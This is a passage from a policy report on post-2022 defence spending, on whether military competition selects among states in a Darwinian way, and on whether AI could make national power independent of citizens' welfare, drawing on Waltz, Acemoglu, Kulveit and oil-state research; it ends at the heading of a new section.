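Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 began a large test of these findings. At The Hague in June 2025, NATO members promised to spend 5 per cent of GDP a year on defence and security by 2035, up from the earlier guideline of 2 per cent. Core defence accounts for 3.5 percentage points, and up to 1.5 can go to things like infrastructure, networks and civil preparedness, some of which governments would have paid for anyway. The Kiel Institute's *Rearming for deterrence and war* (2025) describes the build-up as among the largest in Western industrialised countries in 150 years.

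IPS's *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices* (2026), a reprint of an IMF blog post, points out that the increase from 2 to 5 per cent is close to the size of the average boom since 1946. But those booms took less than three years, and NATO governments gave themselves ten, which leaves more time for growth and taxes to pay for the increase. In August 2025 NATO estimated that its European members and Canada would spend 2.27 per cent of GDP on defence that year, with only Poland, Lithuania and Latvia above 3.5 per cent.

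Governments with low debts borrowed to pay for defence. In March 2025 Germany changed its constitution to exempt defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP from its limit on borrowing. Its 2026 budget gave the armed forces about €108 billion, including €25.5 billion from a special fund, and the government planned to raise defence spending to 3.5 per cent of GDP in 2029. Sweden's parties agreed in June 2025 to borrow up to 300 billion kronor for defence. The European Commission let members exceed the EU's spending limits by up to 1.5 per cent of GDP a year for four years if the money went to defence, and offered €150 billion in loans for joint purchases.

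Other governments sought more tax revenue. Estonia raised its value-added tax from 22 to 24 per cent in July 2025, with defence as a main reason. Denmark abolished a public holiday from 2024 so that people would work an extra day and pay tax on the earnings. The government expected this to bring in about 3 billion kroner a year.

In February 2025 Britain announced that it would raise defence spending to 2.5 per cent of GDP from April 2027. It would pay for this by cutting foreign aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income, rather than by cutting social spending. In the Kiel data, foreign affairs budgets usually held steady or grew during past military build-ups. Most of the people who lose from the aid cut live in poor countries and cannot vote in Britain.

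Poland has borrowed to fund both military and social spending. Its 2026 budget set aside about 200 billion zloty for defence, roughly 4.8 per cent of GDP, and kept the monthly benefit of 800 zloty per child, raised from 500 in 2024. The government expected a deficit of about 6.5 per cent of GDP.

Borrowing on this scale may be harder than it was in most past build-ups. The Center for Global Development's *From Peace Dividend to Defense Buildup* notes that public debt in advanced economies averages more than 100 per cent of GDP, and pensions and health care for ageing populations cost more each year. France has both problems, and its debt is well above that average. In July 2025 the prime minister, François Bayrou, proposed freezing pensions and benefits for a year and abolishing two public holidays to reduce the deficit while spending more on the armed forces. Parliament voted him out in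 September. His successor, Sébastien Lecornu, suspended a planned rise in the pension age to keep his government in power, and the 2026 budget still gave the armed forces over €6 billion more than the year before.

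## Whether competition among states is Darwinian selection

Most rich countries that rearmed after 1945 did so without cutting social spending. That would need explaining if military competition worked on states as natural selection works on animals, because states that spent on their citizens' comfort should gradually have given way to states that did not. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1924–2013) did the most to bring the idea of selection into international relations. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that states under anarchy tend to become alike through selection and socialisation.

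Waltz took selection from economics rather than biology. Firms that keep losing money close, so the survivors are those that behaved as if they were maximising profit, whether or not their managers intended to. States that follow successful practices likewise prosper, and the others lose ground. Waltz also described socialisation, in which states in constant contact pick up the same conventions. His example was the Soviet government, which at first scorned ordinary diplomacy but by 1922 was sending delegates to a conference at Genoa, with instructions from Lenin to avoid frightening language.

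John Mearsheimer, another American political scientist, points out in *Reckless States and Realism* (2009) that Waltz did not assume that states are rational. In Waltz's theory, states may often ignore the balance of power, and those that do suffer for it. The theory therefore relies mainly on selection, which would be unnecessary if every ruler reasoned his way to the right policy.

Waltz's best example of states becoming alike is a case of copying. Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, and the other continental powers and Japan soon imitated its general staff, the permanent body of officers who planned its wars. Britain and the United States did not, which Waltz attributed to their being outside the immediate contest. He also conceded that states seldom die. He would sooner bet on the Soviet Union, Thailand and "perhaps even" Uganda surviving another century than on Ford and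 IBM. The Soviet Union dissolved twelve years later without being conquered.

### What selection needs

Biologists usually call a process Darwinian selection only if individuals vary in a trait, pass it on, and survive or reproduce better or worse because of it. In practice, there must also be enough cases to distinguish the trait's effect from luck, which matters when numbers are small.

States vary. Venice, the Hanseatic League, Poland and Prussia raised money and men in very different ways, and governments today collect from under 15 per cent of national income in many poor countries to more than 40 per cent in France and Denmark.

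Inheritance is harder to find among states, because they rarely have offspring. A few do, in the sense that Canada and Australia took over British courts and parliamentary government. Other states only carry their own institutions forward in time. Selection can still work if states with certain institutions grow faster than others, as long as those institutions last. But unlike organisms, states can deliberately change the traits they carry forward, and they can do so much faster than states die out. British government spending, for example, more than quadrupled in the nine years after 1688.

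The evidence that the right traits helped states survive is mixed. Cederman and colleagues found that large states gained more land in war, but they did not measure taxes. Poland taxed little and disappeared, but the Dutch Republic taxed its people more heavily than Britain did, and French armies still overran it in 1795. Fazal found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival.

The small number of cases is the weakest point. In the earlier example of ten states, three of the five without big armies disappeared. If three of the ten had disappeared at random, all three would have come from that group one time in twelve. If there were a hundred states, half of them without big armies, and thirty disappeared, all thirty would come from that half by chance about one time in 600 billion. Historians of Europe's great powers nearly always have only a few cases, as in the first example.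 Biologists call change produced by chance in a small population "drift".

### Selection and copying in one equation

George Price, an American who was working in London, published an equation in 1970 that splits any change in an average into a part due to selection and a part due to change within the individuals. For states, let *z* be a state's tax rate, *w* its later size as a multiple of its starting size, and Δ*z* the change in its own tax rate. If the states start out equal in size, the change in the size-weighted average tax rate is

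Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*) / *w̄*

The bar means an average, and E means the average across states. Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance, which is positive when states with high taxes grow more than states with low taxes. The term containing it is the effect of selection, and the other term is the effect of states changing their own taxes, with bigger states given more weight.

Suppose four states of equal size tax income at 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent, an average of 12.5 per cent. The state with the highest tax then takes half the land of the state with the lowest, so their relative sizes become 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5. The tax rates differ from their average by −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5 points, and the sizes differ from their average of 1 by −0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5. The products of these pairs are 3.75, 0, 0 and 3.75, which average 1.875. Selection has therefore raised the average tax rate,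 weighted by size, by 1.875 points to 14.375 per cent, although no state has died and none has changed its taxes.

The table adds copying, and a harsher case in which the lightest taxer loses all its land to the heaviest.

| What happens | New weighted average | Due to selection | Due to change within states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal growth only | 14.4% | 1.9 points | 0 |
| Unequal growth, and every state raises its rate by 5 points | 19.4% | 1.9 points | 5.0 points |
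| Unequal growth, and every state closes half the gap between itself and the heaviest taxer | 17.2% | 1.9 points | 2.8 points |
| The heaviest taxer absorbs the lightest, and nobody copies | 16.3% | 3.8 points | 0 |

If every state rises by 5 points through copying, copying accounts for 73 per cent of the change. That case is slightly odd, because the heaviest taxer has no state above it to copy. If states close only half the gap, copying still accounts for 60 per cent.

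The equation also limits how far selection can raise the average. Unequal growth and conquest only change how much each existing tax rate counts, so unless rates change inside states, the average in this example could never pass 20 per cent, even if one state took everything. By Karaman and Pamuk's figures, revenue per head in the leading states rose from under five days' wages in the early sixteenth century to more than ten in the late eighteenth. Conquest among states that collect five days' wages cannot produce an average of ten, so most of the rise must have happened inside states that existed throughout.

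The term for change within states includes invention and domestic politics as well as copying. The covariance term measures only correlation. If the heaviest taxer in the example also had the best harbours, the equation would give the same 1.875 points for taxes, whether or not taxes had anything to do with the conquest.

### The case from cultural evolution

Cultural group selection, a theory from anthropology, deals with the inheritance problem. It holds that customs and institutions spread because the groups that hold them do better than other groups. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who developed the theory from the 1980s, wanted to explain why people cooperate in societies of thousands or millions of strangers. In their account, people inherit culture by learning it. Conformity and the punishment of rule-breakers keep each group's customs stable, and migrants tend to adopt local ways,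 so groups stay different even though people move between them. In 2009 Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath compared neighbouring countries using surveys of people's values. About 8 per cent of the variation in the answers lay between countries rather than within them, compared with about half a per cent of genetic variation.

A custom that helps a group can spread because the group grows or conquers its neighbours, because outsiders copy it, or because people leave failing groups for successful ones, as towns did in Spruyt's account of medieval Europe when they went over to territorial kings. Boyd and Richerson count all of these as selection, and much of the argument over whether states undergo Darwinian selection is about whether to accept this definition. For example, France and Japan copied the Prussian general staff, which looks like selection to somebody who counts practices,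 because a successful one multiplied, but like emulation to somebody who counts states, because France and Japan were the same states before and after.

On the narrower definition, evidence from the theory's proponents suggests that selection is slow. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used anthropologists' records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate that about 2 to 31 per cent of groups disappeared each generation, depending on the region. Some members of these groups usually survived and scattered among relatives elsewhere. The paper concluded that, at those rates, selection would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread a single custom.

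Before 1945, about one state died every three years, by Fazal's count. In a world with perhaps 65 states, that is about 12 per cent in a generation of 25 years. Suppose that 20 per cent of states without some useful practice die each generation, compared with 4 per cent of states with it, and that the survivors fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. A practice that begins in one state in ten would then take about 24 generations, or 600 years, to reach nine in ten. By contrast, Europe's continental armies adopted the general staff in a few years.

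Over thousands of years, though, conquest has time to select among societies. Peter Turchin, who trained as an ecologist, and three colleagues tested this in 2013 with a simulation of Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BC to AD 1500. They divided the farming regions into squares, each of which began as a separate small society. Some societies acquired institutions that help a large population hold together but are a burden to maintain. Societies tended to lose these institutions unless war favoured those that had them. Chariots and cavalry spread outward from the steppe and made war more intense. Larger societies with more of these institutions usually won, and could impose them on the losers. The simulation accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in where large states actually existed, but only 16 per cent when it left out the spread of military technology.

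The gap between 65 and 16 is large, but it shows only that conquest could have produced the pattern. Regions near the steppe had other things in common, including long-distance trade, that might also explain it. Even in the simulation, weapons spread from neighbour to neighbour rather than by conquest.

In 2022, a larger group led by Turchin published a different kind of test, which compared 17 possible causes of social complexity using Seshat, a databank in which historians and archaeologists code the features of past societies. The model that fitted best combined agricultural productivity with the adoption of military technology, above all iron weapons and cavalry. It left out the variables representing public works and class conflict. Gaps in Seshat can greatly affect results, however. In 2021, Turchin and his co-authors retracted a study of religion based on Seshat after critics showed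 that it had treated missing records as evidence that a belief was absent.

### Microstates and the lessons of war

In "War, Selection, and Micro-States" (2015), the political scientist Jason Sharman disputes both the claim that competition removes unsuitable states and the claim that states learn from it. He asks why so many tiny countries exist. Tuvalu, in the Pacific, has about 10,000 people and no army. If competition eliminated the weak, such states should have gone first. But their number has grown since 1945, as colonies became independent, and hardly any have disappeared. They haven't come to resemble larger states either. Many hand over functions that theorists consider essential to statehood. Liechtenstein disbanded its army in 1868 and uses the Swiss franc, and Tuvalu earns money by licensing its internet suffix, .tv.

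A defender of Waltz can reply that microstates survive because stronger states protect them or have no reason to want them, and that microstates together hold well under 1 per cent of the world's people, so they barely affect a size-weighted average. Both replies are fair, but the first implies that a state's survival can depend more on its neighbours' intentions than on its own fitness, whereas the theory relies on fitness. The theory also implies that strong states should have done better than they did. Austria-Hungary, the Ottoman Empire and the Soviet Union all had large armies, but all broke up in the twentieth century.

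In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), Sharman argued that rulers learn badly from war because wars are infrequent, each has many causes, and conditions have often changed by the next one. A simple calculation supports him. If a better way of organising an army raised the chance of winning a war from 50 to 60 per cent, a large advantage, the side using it would still have a 29 per cent chance of losing most of seven wars, the number that Britain and France fought between 1689 and 1815. An observer would need to see about 150 wars to be fairly sure that the improvement was real.

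Rulers draw conclusions from one or two wars rather than waiting for 150. French generals decided after 1870 that they had been too passive, and in August 1914 about 27,000 French soldiers died in a single day of attacks. The next generation relied on fortifications, and in 1940 the Germans went around them. Peru's defeat by Chile discredited reformers, although their schools and census had not caused it.

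Rulers may also copy for prestige. Chile had just beaten Peru when it hired a Prussian captain, Emil Körner, to reform its army in 1885, and its cadets still parade in spiked helmets. The political scientist João Resende-Santos concluded that Argentina, Brazil and Chile adopted European military methods mostly out of fear of one another, as Waltz would have expected. The training and conscription support his conclusion, but the helmets are better evidence for Sharman's view that states copy for prestige.

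Miles Kahler urged caution on more general grounds in the 1999 chapter "Evolution, Choice, and International Change". Scholars who use evolutionary arguments must identify what does the selecting and show that it is strong enough to matter. This is hard to do for states, because there are few of them and they rarely die. The survival of one kind of state does not prove that competition favoured it, because its rulers may have chosen its institutions for reasons unrelated to rivals.

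### Adaptation under pressure

Competition could still change states without eliminating any. *Technological Change and the International System* (Milner and Solstad 2021) looks for such an effect in the spread of technology. Most countries get nearly all their technology from abroad, and established businesses often lobby to keep it out. Milner and Solstad argue that governments resist this lobbying more when they fear other states.

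In their model, a government chooses how far to support a new technology, from *s* = 0, where it blocks it, to *s* = 1. Consumers want the technology and existing firms do not. The country may then get into a dispute with another state. If one side is much stronger, the weaker backs down, but if they are close, both escalate. The government ends up choosing the *s* that maximises

3*V*(*s*, τ) + *g*<sub>f</sub>(*s*) + *g*<sub>c</sub>(*s*)

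*V* is the expected outcome of disputes, which improves as *s* rises. It counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all suffer if the country loses. The other terms are what firms lose and consumers gain from the technology itself. The competitiveness of the international system, τ, is the chance of a dispute divided by the spread of power among states. When states are closer in power, τ is higher, an extra unit of *s* improves *V* more, and the government overrides the firms more readily.

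To test this, they tracked twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured adoption by the yearly growth in use per person. Their index of concentration rises when a few states hold most of the world's population, military forces, steel output and energy use. When the index fell by one standard deviation, use per person grew by 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.26. Over twenty years, use of a typical technology would roughly triple at the faster rate and grow 2.3-fold at the slower one. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way round. When they left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict, the effect grew by about 20 per cent.

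Sweden shows how the process might work. Its parliament had rejected public money for railways for more than 25 years, and private schemes in the 1840s had failed. Opponents argued, among other things, that trains would spread cholera. Then in October 1853 the Crimean War broke out between Russia and the Ottoman Empire. Sweden did not fight, but the war dominated the parliamentary session that opened in November. Johan August Gripenstedt, later finance minister, compared railways with fortifications, and parliament agreed to build the railways. By the early 1870s they took almost 15 per cent of government revenue.

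The statistical evidence is weaker than its more than 80,000 observations suggest. Concentration has the same value for every country in a given year, so the test rests on 188 years and a handful of large swings, some of them caused by the world wars. Power and technology are also hard to separate because steel and energy are part of the measure of power, but Milner and Solstad got similar results when they repeated the analysis without them. They explain when the world adopted technology quickly but do not try to explain why some countries were faster than others. The findings therefore support the idea that states adapted to a shared pressure, but leave open whether the slower adopters suffered for it.

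If Milner and Solstad are right, people got telephones and electric light partly because their governments feared other governments. The same fear also led governments to harm their people. Milner and Solstad quote Stalin's 1931 warning that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up. His government took grain from the peasants to pay for machinery, and several million people starved in 1932 and 1933.

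### The claims that survive

The strict Darwinian claim fails for modern states, because there are too few of them and they change their institutions faster than rivals can eliminate them. It may hold for the spread of large societies over millennia. There is better support for the weaker claim that states exposed to strong rivals are more likely to adopt practices they believe to be useful in war. States often misjudge which practices are useful, and a state out of reach of its rivals can ignore such practices, as Britain ignored the general staff for decades.

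Competition by imitation threatens welfare spending much less than competition by elimination does. It need not drive pure welfare spending to zero, because governments copy welfare as well as weapons. David Lloyd George, Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, went to Germany in 1908 to study Bismarck's social insurance, and Britain adopted compulsory health insurance for workers in 1911, during a naval race between the two countries.

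Competition can also reduce a state's relative influence. Suppose two states are equal at first, but one grows by 2 per cent a year and the other, which spends more on its old people, grows by 1.5 per cent. After fifty years the slower one has 44 per cent of their joint income instead of 50. Its income has still doubled, but its government may find it harder to get its way.

How much a state's decline matters depends on its neighbours. Sweden was a great power in the seventeenth century, lost most of its Baltic empire by 1721 and Finland in 1809, and has not fought a war since 1814. It later became one of the richest countries in the world. Poland also declined in the eighteenth century, but it lay between three expanding powers with no sea to protect it, and by 1795 they had divided all its territory among themselves.

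## Whether AI makes national power independent of citizens' welfare

When Britain copied Germany's health insurance in 1911, its navy depended on miners for coal and riveters for ships, so healthier workers also made the country stronger. Much of the welfare spending that has survived military competition had a similar justification. AI systems able to do most work would remove that justification and weaken the link between a state's power and the health, skill and consent of its citizens. This report calls that weakening decoupling.

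National power could become independent of citizens' welfare even if AI stayed under human control. A state principal is the person or group whose intentions a state's AI systems carry out, such as an elected cabinet, a general or a ruling family. Even if every system did what its principal intended, citizens could lose out if the principal no longer needed them.

### The argument from competition

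Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in "Anarchy as Architect" (International Studies Quarterly, 2024) that where states compete hard, technology favours some internal structures over others, and states either move towards the favoured structure or lose ground to those that do. The favoured structure need not be a good one to live under. On this reasoning, rifles and railways gave an advantage to governments that could field millions of fit and willing men, and some of them fed and schooled their people partly for that reason. A technology that let a small staff with large data centres run a powerful state would give an advantage to governments that stopped spending money on their people in this way. Other governments might then copy them, so the change could spread without any state disappearing.

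In 2021 Garfinkel made a related argument about politics inside states. States have existed for about five thousand years, but democracy has been common for only two hundred of them. Following the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, he attributed part of the change to industry. Landowners had good reason to fear voters, who could divide up an estate and farm it without them. Factory owners had less to fear, since a factory is hard to divide and they could threaten to build the next one elsewhere. They also profited from educated workers, who could strike, riot or resist conscription if they had no vote. Full automation would remove most of these reasons to share power. Garfinkel suspects that modern democracies exist in a short period between industrialisation and automation that happens to favour them. He would bet on their decline, though he warns that theories of democratisation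 are very hard to confirm.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes what citizens now supply to the state. They pay taxes, so a government gains when they are productive. They staff the army and the police, so a government cannot antagonise the families its soldiers come from. They also apply the law as officials and judges, using their own discretion. The paper argues that states that keep people in these roles may fall behind rivals that give more of the roles to machines.

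South Korea's martial law crisis showed why it matters that soldiers can refuse orders. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The head of the special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the legislators out and that he had not carried out the order. Within hours, 190 members voted the decree down. The danger in a case like this comes from machines that would obey such an order, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about people losing influence to AI systems.

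Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, takes the argument furthest. He argues that if a country's output, inventions and military strength stopped depending on the size of its population, its elites would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a universal basic income. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but disastrous outcome.

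### An illustrative budget

A simple model shows how much depends on the importance of machines. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Suppose a state's power is

*P* = *M*<sup>*a*</sup> × *H*<sup>1−*a*</sup>

The ruler divides a budget *R* between *M*, spending on machines, and *H*, spending on citizens' capacity. Citizens' capacity means the health and schooling that make them useful as soldiers, workers and taxpayers. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how much machines matter.

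Another coin spent on machines adds *aP*/*M* to power, and another coin spent on citizens adds (1 − *a*)*P*/*H*. A ruler who wants only power shifts spending until these gains are equal, which happens when *H* = (1 − *a*)*R*. If *a* is 0.4, citizens get 60 per cent of the budget. That is a plausible starting point, because Kulveit and colleagues report that labour has received around 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and in an economy with this formula each input's share of income equals its exponent.

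| Weight of machines (*a*) | Share spent on citizens | Budget needed to keep that spending level | Power lost by still spending 60% on citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | unchanged | none |
| 0.6 | 40% | 1.5 times as large | 8% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 3 times as large | 28% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 12 times as large | 50% |

When *a* is 0.4, a ruler who spent 5 per cent of the budget on citizens would have about a third of the power of a rival with the same budget who spent 60 per cent. When *a* is 0.95, the ruler who spent 5 per cent would have twice the power of the rival. A budget would take 84 years to grow twelvefold at 3 per cent a year, and 26 years at 10 per cent.

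However, small departures from the power-maximising budget reduce power only slightly. At 0.95, a government that spent 20 per cent on citizens, four times the power-maximising share, would lose only 9 per cent of its power. A government with some margin of safety could easily accept that loss if it wanted to.

The model leaves out the reasons a state might want to spend money on its citizens. It has no voters, no ruler who cares about anyone, and no revolts. Preventing a revolt can be a reason to spend money on people who contribute nothing else to the state's power.

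### Revolt and repression

Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, model an economy in which either machines or workers can do any task. Capitalists own the machines, and workers live on their wages. Some workers get a chance to revolt, and each must decide without knowing exactly how strong the regime is or how many others will join. If enough workers revolt, they take the capital permanently.

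A worker who stays at home keeps the wage *w*. One who joins gives it up, bears a cost *c*, and gains *b* if the revolt succeeds, where *b* rises with the income of capital per worker. When workers are nearly certain of the regime's strength, the standard solution of such a game is that revolts bring down any regime that would fall to a turnout below

1 − (*w* + *c*) / *b*

Suppose the wage is 50, the cost 10 and the gain 100. Any regime that a turnout below 40 per cent would topple is in danger. If automation cuts the wage to 40 and raises the gain to 200, that threshold rises to 75 per cent.

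No single firm considers this when replacing its workers, so firms automate more than capital owners as a group would like. A government acting for those owners can respond by limiting automation. Acemoglu and colleagues retell the story of the Roman emperor Vespasian, who rewarded an engineer for a cheap way to move heavy columns but declined to use it because he had poor people to feed. The government can also provide public goods that workers would lose in a revolt, or it can repress the workers.

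In the model, repression costs a fixed share of output, because a government needs a trained security force no matter how many workers it has to control. Redistribution becomes more expensive as automation advances, because workers have less to lose and the government must give them more to prevent unrest. Past some point, repression is cheaper. It also allows the government to permit more automation, which makes redistribution even more expensive. As capital accumulates, machines eventually take over every task while the government controls workers by force. This happens even if firms can invent new tasks for people. In a version that begins with a democracy, capital owners become less willing to accept elections as their capital grows, and they eventually back a coup.

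As an exception, a government keeps redistributing if the threat of revolt is so weak that a little redistribution deals with it cheaply, or if repression is very expensive. A country with little capital may also start with redistribution, but it later switches to repression if the threat is strong enough.

The paper does not estimate where any real country stands, and it assumes a government that works for the owners of capital from the start. The history it cites is mixed. Mexico's government repressed miners who feared for their jobs, while the American government responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding ways to compensate miners. Brazil used some repression and some compensation with land protesters in the 1990s.

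The model has no foreign rivals, and adding them would probably make things worse for workers. A government that held back automation to keep the peace at home would lose ground to one that did not, so the gentlest of the three options would become the most damaging to the government. Rivalry could also help workers a little, because an enemy can arm rebels, which makes a resentful population a military weakness.

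It is also uncertain how much the threat of revolt ever helped citizens. In *Tearing at the Seams*, von Knebel (2026) notes that heavily armed populations are not noticeably more likely to live in democracies, and doubts that fear of overthrow was the main reason rulers gave people the vote. He gives more weight to rulers' need to recruit willing men for mass armies. If he is right, automating the police would matter less than Acemoglu and colleagues suggest, and automating the army would matter more.

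### What oil states show

Some governments already live on income that their citizens do little to produce. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them sell oil. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI by the token (the small unit of text that a language model processes), warns that a state funded by AI capital would likewise lose its reason to look after its people. It recommends that governments pass the tax before that happens.

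Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those dependent on oil were less democratic than others at similar levels of income. He suggested that their rulers could keep taxes low, buy support and pay for strong security forces. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil countries might differ from others for reasons that predate their oil. They followed each country over time, in some cases from 1800, and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their resource income rose, and some became more democratic.

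Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the relationship changed in the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil industries. Before then foreign companies had kept most of the profits, so rulers had less to spend. Andersen and Ross found the harmful effect in the later period. If they are right, much depends on who receives the profits from AI. A government that owned the data centres would resemble Saudi Arabia after nationalisation. A government that had to tax powerful companies would need their cooperation, but it might still need little from anyone else.

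Oil has done less harm to welfare than to accountability. Oman had only a handful of schools in 1970, and in 2010 the United Nations Development Programme ranked it first among 135 countries for its progress in health, schooling and income over the previous four decades. For much of that time, its sultan ruled without an elected parliament. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's family became rich from oil while children continued to die at rates typical of much poorer countries. When citizens have little power over the government, what they receive depends on the ruler. The Gulf monarchies are generous mainly to citizens, and the migrants who do most of the work there get far less.

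In early 2011, as revolts spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's king promised about $130 billion for jobs, housing and benefits. That March he also sent troops into Bahrain to help its monarchy put down protests. He could afford both redistribution and repression, which Acemoglu and colleagues treat as alternatives.

Oil rulers still need people to guard palaces and fly aircraft. AI could reduce that need too, so the danger may be greater than the experience of oil states suggests. Oman built its schools partly to train Omanis for jobs that foreigners held, and a government with capable machines would have less reason to do that.

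### Whether people would still be needed

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes the idea that AI will make a broad, skilled population unnecessary. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country gains more strength from spreading technologies with many uses, such as electricity and computers, through its whole economy than from leading in their invention. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States trained far more ordinary mechanical engineers, who put machine tools into many industries, and American productivity pulled ahead. Such technologies also spread slowly. Electric motors did not supply half the power in American factories until around 1920, almost forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York.

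On Ding's account, a government that cut schooling to buy more computing power would be making a mistake that benefited its rivals. That account may fit AI less well than it fits electric motors. Engineers had to redesign each factory around the motors, but AI systems that can write software and reorganise an office may do some of the equivalent work themselves. If so, the need for human engineers would shrink as the systems improved.

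Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, make a similar case about war in "Prediction and Judgment" (2022). They treat AI as a way to make predictions more easily. Predictions are useful only with good data and judgment, meaning decisions about what matters and what risks are worth taking. A supply depot has plenty of data and clear goals, so the army can automate much of it. A commander deciding whether to attack has unreliable data, because the enemy is trying to deceive him, and his goals may change during the battle. Easier prediction therefore makes human judgment more valuable. They also expect enemies to attack each other's data.

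Their argument was about the AI of its time, which did narrower tasks than later systems. Neither their argument nor Ding's gives a power-seeking state a reason to pay pensions, and theirs gives it a reason to look after fewer people than Ding's does. An army might need excellent judgment from a few thousand officers and analysts without needing forty million other people to be healthy.

The budget model's formula fixes how the ruler divides the budget, whatever machines cost, so it cannot address the question on which these authors differ from Kulveit and Carvalho. A more general formula lets the division change. Suppose a ruler spends half the budget on machines and half on citizens, and machines then become a hundred times cheaper. If machines easily replace people (an elasticity of substitution of 2), citizens' share falls to 1 per cent. If machines are of little use without skilled people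 (an elasticity of one half), citizens' share rises to 91 per cent, because people have become the scarce part. Ding, Goldfarb and Lindsay describe something like the second case. Past machines often fitted it, which may be why industrial states spent more on schools.

### Soldiers, taxes and jobs so far

Governments still depend heavily on their citizens. The American armed forces have only about 1.3 million people on active duty, around 0.4 per cent of the population, which fits Onorato and colleagues' finding that armies shrank again after 1970. But a long war still needs many people, even when machines do much of the killing. Ukrainian officials have attributed most Russian losses to drones, yet President Volodymyr Zelensky put Ukraine's forces at 880,000 in January 2025. In 2024 Ukraine lowered the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25 because it was short of infantry. In December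 2025 Germany's parliament passed a law intended to increase the armed forces from about 180,000 to 260,000 by the mid-2030s, and 18-year-old men must now complete a questionnaire about serving. Most of the drones in Ukraine have had human pilots, so the war is weak evidence of how autonomous drones would affect the demand for soldiers.

In rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue, and company taxes about an eighth. The income taxes and contributions are levied mostly on wages. Consumption taxes make up most of the rest, and they fall largely on people spending their wages.

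Kulveit and colleagues describe labour's share of income as stable, but Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, collects evidence that it has fallen, though economists measure it in several ways. In the United States it fell from about 64 per cent in the postwar decades to 58 per cent, and across 59 countries it fell by 5 points between 1975 and 2013. In the budget model, the American fall would raise *a* from 0.36 to 0.42. For *a* to reach 0.95, labour's share would have to fall to 5 per cent.

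Earlier automation moved many workers into other jobs. By Boix's figures, the share of working-age Americans in routine occupations fell from almost 45 per cent in the mid-1980s to 31 per cent in 2014, while between 1980 and 2010 managers and professionals grew from 28 to 39 per cent of those employed. Carvalho doubts that this can continue. When machines took over physical tasks, people could move up to mental work, but he sees no obvious next step once machines also think.

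There are limited signs that AI is replacing workers. American unemployment was 4.4 per cent in December 2025. Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues found in 2025 that employment had fallen among workers in their early twenties in the occupations most exposed to AI, but not among older workers in the same occupations. If employers had only stopped hiring beginners, the overall unemployment rate would take years to reflect it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, and that employers may stop teaching them. This would lower the value of citizens to the state before AI had replaced them.

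### A richer state and its voters

Citizens would not necessarily become poorer if national power stopped depending on their welfare. If a state's budget grew twentyfold while citizens' share fell from 60 to 5 per cent, spending on them would still rise by two-thirds. The arms spending needed for deterrence would not necessarily absorb the growth either. If all the amounts in the earlier example adapted from Powell grew twelvefold, each state would spend 240 on arms and have 960 left instead of 80. A government that cared even slightly about its citizens could then keep them in comfort.

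This depends on growth increasing the supply of things people need. Kulveit and colleagues point out that machines also use land, energy and raw materials, and that their demand could raise prices, making food and housing more expensive even as the economy boomed. In Carvalho's scenario there is no boom, and output could even shrink as people lost their incomes and skills.

The outcome also depends on who controls the surplus. Boix expects elections to do much to protect citizens' welfare in rich democracies, because parties competing for votes have to respond to people harmed by AI. Growth makes redistribution easier, because rich people mind a tax less as they get richer. He is more worried about poorer countries, which attract foreign manufacturers mainly with cheap labour. Robots could lead those manufacturers to move their factories back to rich countries before the poorer ones have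 developed strong democratic institutions.

Pensioners are the best evidence for his view. They seldom work and never fight, yet rich countries spend an average of about 8 per cent of GDP on public pensions. Parties protect pensions because old people vote. But younger workers expect to draw a pension themselves, and most of today's pensioners paid contributions while they worked. The vote also depends on soldiers and officials refusing to help a government that ignores the result, as those in South Korea did. A majority with no economic or military power would have to rely on the vote alone, and on its rulers' willingness to hold the next election.

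Alaska comes close to a democracy that lives on rents. It abolished its income tax in 1980, and since 1982 it has paid every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The payments are popular, but in 2016, when oil prices were low, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend. The state's supreme court upheld his decision the next year. Walker gave up his campaign for re-election in 2018, and the winner, Mike Dunleavy, had promised to pay the dividend in full. Alaskans could punish a governor this way partly because the courts and armed forces that guaranteed their elections belonged to a much larger country, which did not depend on their oil.

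## Whether AI could make conquest pay again

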